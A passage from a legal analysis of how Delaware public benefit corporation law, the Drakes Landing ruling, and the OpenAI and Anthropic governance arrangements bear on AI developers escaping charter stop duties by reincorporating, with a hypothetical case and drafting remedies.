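Section 365(c) makes the shared-benefit problem worse for plaintiffs. A director's "ownership of or other interest in" the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict, unless it would create one at an ordinary company. "Other interest" probably includes stock options, which can gain proportionally more than shares. If a share rises from $100 to $105, the profit from exercising an option to buy it at $95 doubles from $5 to $10. A plaintiff could argue that such an option would create a conflict at any company, but a cash bonus is better evidence of one.

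Directors without a conflict are also unlikely to owe damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, their failure to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under Delaware's rules on exculpation clauses. If the charter has an exculpation clause, stockholders will usually have to seek a court order instead of money, so it is important to sue before the conversion takes effect.

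#### Who can sue

The people a stop duty protects cannot enforce the balancing requirement. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. If an unsafe model disabled a town's hospital, the town might sue the developer for negligence, but it could not sue the directors for giving its interests too little weight.

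Section 367 also bars most stockholders from suing to enforce the balancing requirement. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares, or $2 million of its stock if the company is listed on a national exchange and that amount is smaller. In 2019 the section was headed *Derivative Suits* and covered only suits on the company's behalf, but it now covers any type of action to enforce the requirement.

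Going public therefore makes a large developer much easier to sue. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million Anthropic shares were about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. At the offering price, 2 percent of the company would have been worth about $28 billion. Once the shares were listed, investors needed only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares. If Anthropic moved to Texas and adopted the 3 percent minimum that Tesla chose, investors would need about $42 billion of stock to sue on its behalf.

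Section 367 should not apply to a separate charter clause that orders the developer to stop. Such a clause is a fixed rule, so a stockholder who sues over a breach is not asking a judge to review how the directors balanced competing interests. Owning a single share might then be enough to sue. The defendants would have a better argument that Section 367 applies if the charter mentioned stopping only in its description of the public benefit, because stopping would then be part of one of the three interests the directors balance.

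#### The special vote that Delaware removed

Until 2020, a public benefit corporation needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to delete its public benefit provisions or merge into a company without them. Section 363 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) was headed "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights." The current section 363 requires no special vote and covers only mergers involving nonprofits.

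Conversions no longer need a special vote either. A public benefit corporation can therefore give up its status by a majority vote, whether it stays in Delaware or moves to another state, unless its charter requires more. Delaware's balancing duty ends when the company leaves, and a similar duty applies afterward only if the new state's law and the new charter provide one.

### The *Drakes Landing* decision

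On July 29, 2026, the Court of Chancery issued its first written decision on what directors of a public benefit corporation owe when control of the company changes hands, according to *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). The case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students.

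MPower was short of cash in early 2025. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, held $108.9 million of its debt and about 25.5 percent of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's nine directors. These figures come from Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026).

The two firms offered another $20 million, according to *Delaware Chancery* (2026). In return, they wanted the right to turn their old and new debt into shares at $2.25 each, far below the price in MPower's 2021 financing round. They would own about 85 percent of the company if they used that right in full.

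A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, and then approved the deal. MPower did not hold a stockholder vote, although the plaintiffs alleged that its chief executive and its lawyers had recommended one. The plaintiffs also alleged that the adviser had made little effort to find other financing and that Tilden Park's directors had influenced the committee.

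#### No duty to get the highest price

Under the 1986 *Revlon* case, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price reasonably available. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), says Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner.

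Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have this duty. He thought a rule focused on price was incompatible with the statute's instruction to balance three interests (Cooley, 2026). He left open whether judges should still review such deals under a modified test he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny."

Cook did not need to settle that question because the plaintiffs had not pleaded enough to overcome the safe harbor. They conceded that the committee was disinterested and did not argue that the deal was so one-sided that no reasonable person would accept it, so they could win only by showing that the directors were uninformed. Their allegations on that point all concerned the search for a better price and did not address MPower's public benefit or the people its conduct affected. Cook held that these allegations were not enough, even under enhanced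 scrutiny. He dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot file a revised complaint.

#### A board that weighs safety and leaves anyway

The decision favors a developer whose directors consider safety carefully and then decide to escape a stop duty. Suppose they study a model's test results, hear from outside evaluators and conclude that stopping would only let less careful competitors take the lead. If their only personal stake is in the company's stock, their decision is probably informed and disinterested. A judge might think it wrong but would be unlikely to find that no sensible person could approve it.

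A plaintiff could do better than MPower's investors by alleging specific failures on each of the three interests. For example, the board might have discussed taxes and lawsuits in Nevada without asking its own safety staff what would happen if the duty ended. The plaintiff could also use the statements that Section 366 requires the company to give stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, since an earlier one might have described the stop duty as essential.

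Morrison Foerster advises boards to record in their minutes that they considered all three interests, so a board that follows this advice can prepare much of its defense before anyone sues.

Morrison Foerster also suggests that, on Cook's reasoning, a director might have a defense after considering only one of the three interests. That reading would protect a board that considered profits and ignored safety. A later judge should hesitate to adopt it, since the statute requires directors to balance all three interests and the MPower plaintiffs had left two of them out of their complaint.

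Stockholders could also argue that directors cannot "balance" a public benefit by abolishing it, though this is difficult to argue now that the legislature lets an ordinary majority remove the public benefit provisions. Cook did not have to consider a transaction that ended the balancing duty, because MPower remained a public benefit corporation.

The safe harbor covers directors but does not mention controlling stockholders, so a founder who gains a unique benefit could still face a claim as a controller. It also does not permit directors to break a charter rule while the company is still a Delaware corporation.

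### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

Because outsiders cannot enforce the directors' balancing duty, a developer that wants a lasting check on itself has to give someone a separate legal right. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has several such rights from the October 2025 reorganization, which made OpenAI's business a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to the reorganization in exchange for commitments about control and safety.

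The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main terms:

- The foundation appoints the public benefit corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds.
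- A contract between the foundation and the company gives that committee an effective right of approval over safety decisions.

The committee has the power to stop a release, but the memorandum does not describe any event that would require it to, so the arrangement is not a stop duty. The value of the power depends on whether the foundation is willing to use it.

The foundation's record gives some reason for doubt. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. But he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop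 an AI Company?*

#### What the terms cover

The memorandum does not mention a conversion or a change in the state of incorporation. It requires the foundation to notify California's attorney general 21 days before agreeing to move either organization's headquarters out of the state, but OpenAI could become a Nevada corporation without moving its headquarters.

The foundation's consent rights are broader but also have gaps. The company needs the foundation's written approval to amend the charter article that states the mission. The memorandum's description of that right does not mention mergers or conversions, so under the reasoning in the Trade Desk case, a conversion might not require the foundation's approval.

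Another term requires consent to charter changes, "including by way of merger or otherwise," that disproportionately harm the foundation as the holder of its special Class N shares. This term would probably cover a conversion that ended the foundation's power to appoint directors, but it might not cover one that ended only the mission-only rule for safety decisions, because that rule gives the Class N shares no special rights. The memorandum leaves the details to OpenAI's definitive documents, which could give more protection.

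In practice, the foundation's power over the board matters more than these words. A conversion starts with a board resolution, and the foundation could remove the directors before they adopted it. The greater risk is that the foundation would support the conversion, especially since its board and the corporation's can share most of their members.

The attorneys general would then be the remaining check. Unlike the directors of a public benefit corporation, the foundation's directors owe duties to its mission and to the public. Delaware's attorney general represents the foundation's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

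The Delaware announcement doesn't mention conversion or a change of state either, but it entitles the attorney general to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance." It would be hard to argue that a move to another state's corporate law is not such a change.

California's attorney general must also receive 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or to a charter amendment that materially weakens its Class N shares. OpenAI might argue that a conversion does not "amend" the charter, but disputes under the memorandum go to a San Francisco court, which need not read the word as narrowly as Delaware judges do. Notice would not give the attorney general a veto, but it would allow time to ask a court to intervene.

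If the public benefit corporation reincorporated outside Delaware and the foundation stayed, the effect on each protection would depend largely on what makes that protection legally binding.

| Protection | Source | Probable effect of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-only rule for safety decisions | The company's charter | Ends unless the new charter repeats it |
| Foundation's power to appoint directors | The company's charter | Ends if the new charter omits it, but the foundation's consent is probably necessary |
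| Safety committee's approval right | A contract with the company | Continues |
| Notice to California's attorney general | The memorandum | Continues |
| Delaware's supervision of the foundation | Nonprofit law | Continues |

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a comparable role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share. It elects a majority of the directors but does not otherwise vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. A conversion would normally be one of those matters, so the founders' 50.1 percent could supply the stockholder approval without any votes from the trust or the public.

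The trust's main protection is that the board must approve a conversion first. Ortutay reports that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and other stockholders, including the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control. If the other six split evenly over leaving Delaware, the seventh would decide. Gadinis warns that the trust might be unable to remove a board majority it disagreed with.

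The prospectus's summary of the share classes does not mention conversion to another state. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), examines the charter Anthropic adopted in September, before the offering. That charter required the trust's consent to turn the Class T share into ordinary stock and entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The account mentions no right to block a conversion to another state or to receive notice of one. Anthropic changed its share structure again for the offering, and the trust can veto a conversion as a stockholder only if the resulting charter gives it that right.

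Stockholders may also be able to overrule the trust without leaving Delaware. The trust's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough supermajority could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. loops found no such mechanism in the September charter and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

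According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions if someone who did not share its mission obtained the Class T share. A conversion could remove that protection and the trust's power, since both depend on the Delaware charter.

A conversion that eliminated the Class T share would largely avoid the shared-benefit problem, because the founders' votes would then decide every board seat instead of three, and no other stockholder would gain that power. The trust could cite *Crane* to argue for entire fairness, even if the founders' real aim was to escape a safety restriction that had cost every stockholder money.

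The trust would find it harder to sue over a failure to balance. Its one share is far less than 2 percent of the company and is unlikely to have a market value of $2 million, because it has no economic rights and the trust cannot sell it. The trust would therefore have to join with investors who owned about 24,100 Class A shares, worth $2 million at the offering price. It would not need their help to sue over the loss of its own right to elect directors.

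## A worked case of an AI developer converting to escape a stop duty

No published charter of a major AI developer appears to contain a true stop duty, so the case below is hypothetical. Anthropic and OpenAI have given certain people the power to stop, but the charter terms they have disclosed do not specify an event that would require anyone to use it.

AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined an earlier version of Anthropic's charter and identified the public benefit clause and the rules for the trust's Class T stock as departures from standard terms. loops's account of the September 2026 version does not mention a stop duty either. The prospectus does not make clear who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate to leave that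 decision to the board. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

OpenAI's corporate charter makes the nonprofit's mission the company's public benefit, according to Not For Private Gain's *november update*. This guides what directors consider on safety questions but doesn't specify when they must stop. OpenAI once made a promise that resembled a stop duty in the 2018 OpenAI Charter, which was a policy statement, not a certificate of incorporation. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." OpenAI published new principles in 2026 that omit this promise, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*. A company can normally change a policy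 statement without asking its stockholders.

### The developer and its charter

The hypothetical developer is a private Delaware public benefit corporation worth $20 billion. Its situation is as follows:

- Article Nine of its charter names a test of how much AI research a model can do unaided. If a model in training scores above 60 percent, the developer must halt that training until an outside evaluator certifies its safeguards.
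- Amending or repealing Article Nine takes 75 percent of all votes. The clause does not mention mergers or conversions.
- Two founders run the company and have agreed to vote together. They hold 46 percent of the votes and 20 percent of the shares, and a court would probably treat them as a controlling stockholder.
- A pension fund owns 3 percent of the shares and wants to keep Article Nine.
- The founders want to convert the developer into a Nevada corporation. Its new charter would omit Article Nine, and its new bylaws would send internal disputes to Nevada courts.

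The founders need another 29 percentage points of the vote to amend Article Nine, which is about 54 percent of the outside votes. They need just over 4 points to convert, or a little more than 7 percent of the outside votes, so the support of one investor with 5 percent of all votes is enough for a conversion.

Opponents can block an amendment with about 46 percent of the outside votes, but they would need about 93 percent to block the conversion.

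### A year before any model nears the threshold

The developer's best model scores 20 percent, and staff expect to reach 60 percent in about a year. The founders say Nevada is cheaper and more predictable.

The conversion needs a majority of all votes. The Trade Desk and Tesla decisions settled this rule in the Court of Chancery, but the Delaware Supreme Court has not ruled on it. The required vote is the same at all three dates because nothing in section 266 depends on why a company wants to leave.

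A court would probably apply the business judgment rule. The TripAdvisor ruling settles that general protection from future lawsuits does not trigger entire fairness on a clear day. Applying the same standard to the loss of Article Nine is an inference, based on the fact that every share gains proportionally if the developer can train more freely. The fund's best reply, for which it could cite *Crane*, is that outside investors also lose their power to block an amendment. But nobody expects to use that power for a year, so a judge may think its loss too speculative to matter. The founders would be safer if they gave a committee of independent directors the power to reject the move and obtained its approval.

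Any stockholder can allege that the founders or directors breached their duties in approving the conversion. To claim that the directors failed to balance the three interests of a public benefit corporation, the statute requires a plaintiff to own 2 percent of the shares, which the fund does. It also bars people who fear the developer's models but own no stock from bringing either claim.

The Court of Chancery would hear a suit filed before the conversion. If the fund sued afterward, the new bylaws would probably require it to sue in Nevada. Under Section 266(e), a judge there would still apply Delaware law to what the directors did before the conversion. The Tesla decision supports enforcing the bylaw, but it came from a trial court.

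At this date, there is no dangerous training for a judge to halt. The fund could ask for an order blocking the conversion, but the request would probably fail under the business judgment rule. The fund could instead demand appraisal, which might require the developer to pay about $600 million in cash. That could make the founders reconsider, but if the developer paid, the conversion would still remove Article Nine.

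### After the test, but before the board acts

A year later, the developer is 40 days into a 120-day training run that costs $2 million a day. On a Monday morning, the model scores 64 percent on a scheduled test. Article Nine requires an immediate halt, but the founders see the score and let the run continue. On Thursday, the directors approve the conversion without discussing whether to stop the run. The same day, the founders and the friendly investor sign written consents. The conversion takes effect on Friday morning.

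A majority is still enough, and by using written consent the founders avoid the 20 days' notice that a stockholder meeting would require.

#### Why strict review is more likely but uncertain

The founders have now knowingly caused the company to break its charter, which is a breach of duty under Delaware law. An exculpation clause would not protect them. If the founders hid the score, they deceived the board and left it uninformed about the most important fact. If the directors knew the score, they approved a move that would end a duty the company was already violating. Directors who had made no arrangement to hear about such results could face a separate claim, because Delaware treats a bad-faith failure to monitor the company as disloyalty.

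These facts make entire fairness more likely than it was a year earlier, but that conclusion is still an inference. Under *Riverstone*, the possible liability must be large enough to matter to the insiders. The company spent about $8 million on four days of forbidden training, which may have raised the model's value by much more. The shared-benefit problem therefore also affects damages, because the founders could argue that their breach cost the company nothing and that they had no serious damages to escape.

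The fund's argument under *Crane* is now stronger. Outside investors had a blocking power that they were about to need, and the founders removed it within a week. A message in which one founder told the other that investors would never agree to repeal Article Nine would be valuable evidence.

Article Nine applies as soon as a model scores above 60 percent. If it instead applied only when "the board determines" that a model had crossed the threshold, the founders could argue that there was no breach before the board made that determination.

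#### Who could sue, and where

The fund can bring the claims it had a year earlier, and it can also sue to enforce Article Nine, for which a single share is probably enough. Section 124 of the corporation statute also lets a stockholder, or Delaware's attorney general, ask a court to stop a company from acting beyond its powers. That section is settled law, but it is open to argument whether Article Nine limits the company's powers or only governs its managers' conduct. Drafters could reduce this uncertainty by stating that the company has no power to continue training past the threshold.

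Nobody is likely to sue that week, because only insiders know about the score. A suit filed before Friday would belong in the Court of Chancery. After that, the founders would rely on the Nevada bylaw. The fund could respond that the Tesla decision rested partly on a stockholder vote, and that the outside investors here had no chance to vote.

The developer's training run has 80 days left, and a dispute over which court should hear the case can last longer than that. The Court of Chancery took almost two years to decide that question for the three Tesla suits. Most of that delay came before the case reached Vice Chancellor David, who ruled 11 days after receiving it, according to Foley.

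#### What a judge could still stop

Before Friday, the fund could ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. It would have to show a plausible claim and an imminent harm that money could not repair, and the judge would weigh that harm against the harm that waiting would cause the developer. Although these requirements are settled, it is unclear how a judge would apply them to a stop duty. The fund might struggle to show financial harm from a run that could raise the value of its shares, so it would have to argue that losing a charter protection is itself an irreparable harm.

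Once the conversion takes effect, Article Nine is probably no longer in force. A judge could hold the founders liable for the four days before the conversion, but damages do not undo a training run. The developer keeps the model and can copy it or use its output to train other models.

A more inventive judge might order the developer to discard everything the model learned after Monday's test. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so this could be practical. But the developer could then restart training from Monday's copy as a Nevada corporation without breaking any rule in its new charter. It would lose four days and about $8 million because of the order.

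A cautious founder would avoid even that problem by pausing the run on Monday, completing the conversion on Friday and resuming that afternoon, so the stop duty would delay training by less than a week. The developer would have obeyed Article Nine for as long as it applied, and the fund could challenge only the conversion.

The middle date matters most because, in the days between the test and the complaint, the founders may have broken Delaware law but nobody who would object knows about it. A year earlier, there is time to sue but no breach. Once a stockholder has complained, somebody outside the company knows enough to go to court.

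### After a stockholder demands compliance

Suppose instead that the founders prepare the conversion only after the pension fund has made a demand. The run continues for a week after the test, and an employee tells the fund about the score. The fund then writes to the directors demanding that they halt training and hand over the test records.

The founders still need only a majority. The friendly investor may hesitate to sign because it would help end a duty that another stockholder has accused the company of breaching, but the law does not require anyone else's vote.

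The conversion no longer happens on a clear day, because the fund can allege that the founders are moving the company to avoid threatened litigation. Entire fairness review is more likely than at either earlier date, but it is not certain. *Orloff* and *Sutherland* suggest that directors can still protect themselves after a demand for records, unless doing so impairs a claim.

The conversion would remove Article Nine and probably end the fund's claim for an order to halt future training, but the fund's right to damages for the past week would survive. The founders would answer a fairness claim by arguing that escaping the order benefits every stockholder alike. The fund would therefore do better to argue first that the training is unlawful, since that argument does not depend on the standard of review. It could add the fairness claim in case the founders received something of their own, such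 as a bonus for finishing the model.

A committee's approval would also count for less now, because directors who had received the demand and let the run continue would be deciding whether the company should leave while facing a claim for letting it continue.

The Court of Chancery is more likely to keep the case at this date, provided the fund acts quickly. David enforced Tesla's new bylaw partly because Tesla had announced it before anyone sued and it took effect before the cases had advanced. Neither reason applies if the fund sues before the developer announces the conversion and the judge has already heard a request for a restraining order when the conversion takes effect. This is an inference, because no Delaware decision has dealt with those facts.

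The fund should ask the judge for one order halting the run and another barring the developer from filing its certificate of conversion until a full hearing. The first is easier to justify because Article Nine is still in force and the developer is breaking it. But on its own, that order would last only until the conversion took effect, which could be within days.

The second order is harder to get. The developer would argue that a majority can lawfully end Article Nine by converting, so the fund has no lasting right for the judge to protect. David's reasoning in the Tesla case supports that argument. The fund could reply that the founders may be leaving unfairly, and that a later ruling would be worthless if the run finished first. On that view, the judge would need to decide only that the fairness claim deserved a hearing, and could postpone the conversion until that hearing.

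The fund would also need money for security. A plaintiff who obtains a restraining order or preliminary injunction must normally provide it so that the defendant can recover some of its losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a halt costs this developer $2 million a day, security for a 30-day halt could reach $60 million. The judge sets the amount and might ask for much less, but a small stockholder could not safely assume that.

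Even a fast ruling might come late. About seven weeks after The Trade Desk's board approved the company's move, the Court of Chancery decided which vote the move needed. That case was expedited and depended on a question of law. A similar wait would use more than half of the 80 days left in the developer's run on the day of the test.

### Rerunning the case with better drafting

The founders' plan works because Article Nine depends on a charter that an ordinary majority can replace. Different drafting could make the charter harder to replace or put the duty outside it. The table applies four alternatives to the middle date, when the founders want to finish the move within a week.

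| Drafting | Can the founders convert within a week? | Does a duty to stop remain afterward? |
|---|---|---|
| Original Article Nine | Yes, with one friendly investor | Probably not |
| 75 percent vote that names conversions | Only with about 54 percent of the outside votes | Not if they win the vote |
| Consent of a separate share class | Only if its holder agrees | Not if its holder agrees |
| Contract with an outside body | Yes | Yes |
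| Undertaking to a regulator | Yes, unless it requires notice or consent first | Yes, if the undertaking itself contains the duty |

#### A vote clause that names conversions

The developer could require 75 percent of the votes for any merger, conversion or similar transaction that removes Article Nine. The friendly investor's 5 percent would fall far short of the extra votes the founders need at any of the three dates. The founders would have to approach most of the outside investors, and at the middle date someone would very likely ask about the latest test.

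The clause would not help if the outside investors agreed with the founders. The investors share the profits from faster training, so many might vote to remove the duty. Blocking the removal takes more than 25 percent of all votes, and the pension fund does not have that many alone. The founders could also try to dilute their opponents by issuing new voting shares to allies, though they would have to issue 116 new votes for every 100 existing ones to reach 75 percent without any existing outside votes. A judge would probably be suspicious of such an issuance.

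A more serious gap is that Article Nine binds only the developer, so the founders could license the half-trained model to a separate company and finish training it there. The article therefore needs to cover subsidiaries and affiliates, and the vote clause needs to cover any model transfer that would avoid the duty.

A company can have a good reason to move, such as lower taxes. Weinstein and colleagues report that Gaxos.ai expected to pay $200,000 in Delaware franchise tax for 2024, but only $675 in Nevada. A company in that position should be able to leave by an ordinary majority if it copies the stop duty and its 75 percent requirement into the new charter. Without that exception, holders of slightly more than a quarter of the votes could block a harmless move that would save the company money.

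Copying the clause does not preserve every protection. Nevada judges would interpret it, and directors who breached it carelessly would owe no damages under Nevada's default rules. The fund could still ask for a court order to stop.

#### A separate share class

Investors' shared interest in faster training would matter less if someone without that interest controlled the decision. The developer could issue a single special share, with no claim on profits, to an independent trust and require the trust's consent to any transaction that removed Article Nine. In the middle-date case, the trust could block the conversion even if every investor supported it.

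If the founders went ahead without its consent, the trust could sue for breach of its consent right without first proving that the move was unfair. If they used a type of transaction that the clause did not cover, the trust could cite *Crane*, because it would have lost a veto that no other stockholder had. A separate class therefore helps the trust under both of Delaware's tests.

The protection depends on the trustees. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stokel-Walker reports that Frazier calls relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The share's holder can also give up its rights. The OpenAI Foundation keeps its main consent rights only while it holds its Class N stock, and under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the foundation's board decides whether to relinquish that stock.

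A veto over the conversion also does not stop the run. The trust needs to know about the test and have an express right to sue over a breach. Article Nine could borrow advance notice from Anthropic's September charter and require the developer to notify the trust when a model scores 50 percent, while there is still time to prepare for a halt.

Of the four alternatives, this one is the hardest on a company with a good reason to move, because a single holder can refuse and cannot be outvoted. Such a share can also be hard to remove by agreement. Under Anthropic's September charter, according to loops, the trust's Class T share could not become ordinary stock without a supermajority of several share classes, even if the trust consented. A developer could reduce the burden by requiring the trust to answer within 30 days and by exempting moves that keep the stop duty, the special share and its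 veto.

#### A contract with an outside body

The developer could also contract with an independent safety organization to stop training at the threshold. The contract would not hinder the founders' move to Nevada, but it would still bind the company after the move, so the cautious founder who paused the run for the conversion could not resume it.

For the same reason, the contract hardly burdens a company with a good reason to move, since it can still change its state of incorporation whenever it likes. The contract becomes a burden if the developer later has a good reason to change the test or the threshold, because it must then persuade the other party, which might refuse or ask for something in return.

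A contract is useful only if the other party is willing to enforce it. OpenAI has such a contract with its foundation, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed this concern by having the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sit only on the foundation's board. An organization with no seats on the developer's board and no stake in its revenue would be a better counterparty.

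The contract should also state that damages are inadequate and that the organization can ask a court to order the developer to stop. Without that term, the developer might choose to breach and pay damages, especially since a safety organization would struggle to prove that it had lost money. A judge might still refuse the order, though Delaware courts often give such clauses considerable weight.

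The founders might claim that the board had no authority to hand such an important decision to an outsider, because Delaware's statute gives the board the job of managing the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. To prepare for that objection, the developer should authorize the contract in its charter before signing it.

#### An undertaking to a regulator

An undertaking can contain the stop duty itself or only a promise to warn a regulator before removing it. The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI is mostly the second kind. Its 21-day notice requirement would be useful at the middle date. A notice counts as filed only if it includes all material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense. If the hypothetical developer had promised such notice before any conversion, its founders could not have finished the move in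 a week without breaking the promise, and they would have had to disclose the test score.

OpenAI's own notice clause does not mention a change in the state of incorporation, so the developer's undertaking would have to add it.

The memorandum said that OpenAI's business would publish the OpenAI Charter, which then included the 2018 promise to stop competing with a safer rival. It did not expressly require OpenAI to keep that promise or leave the wording unchanged. A regulator who wants a stop duty should therefore write the test, the threshold and the required halt into the agreement.

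Stockholders cannot vote away an undertaking as they can a charter clause. OpenAI's memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing. But the pension fund could not enforce a similar agreement if the regulator decided not to act, and the next attorney general might have different priorities. California's leverage over OpenAI came from its authority to supervise charitable assets. The hypothetical developer has no nonprofit parent, so a regulator would need another source of authority, such as a license or the settlement of a lawsuit.

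The direct burden on a company with a good reason to move is a delay of a few weeks and some legal fees. Less predictably, the regulator may also use the opportunity to ask for other things. In its memorandum, OpenAI commits to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' duties, and the document opens with praise for the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to the state.

#### Combining them

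A developer could combine several of these devices. OpenAI already combines two, because the memorandum entitles California's attorney general to receive the safety committee's contract and any material amendment to it.

The best combination for the hypothetical developer would be the contract and the special share. The share lets the trust block a conversion that drops Article Nine, and the contract keeps a duty in force if the trustees give in or the founders find a transaction the clause does not cover. Neither would help much if the founders could keep a test result secret for a week. The contract should therefore let the outside organization run the test itself, or receive each score when the founders do, so that it can go to court on the Monday.
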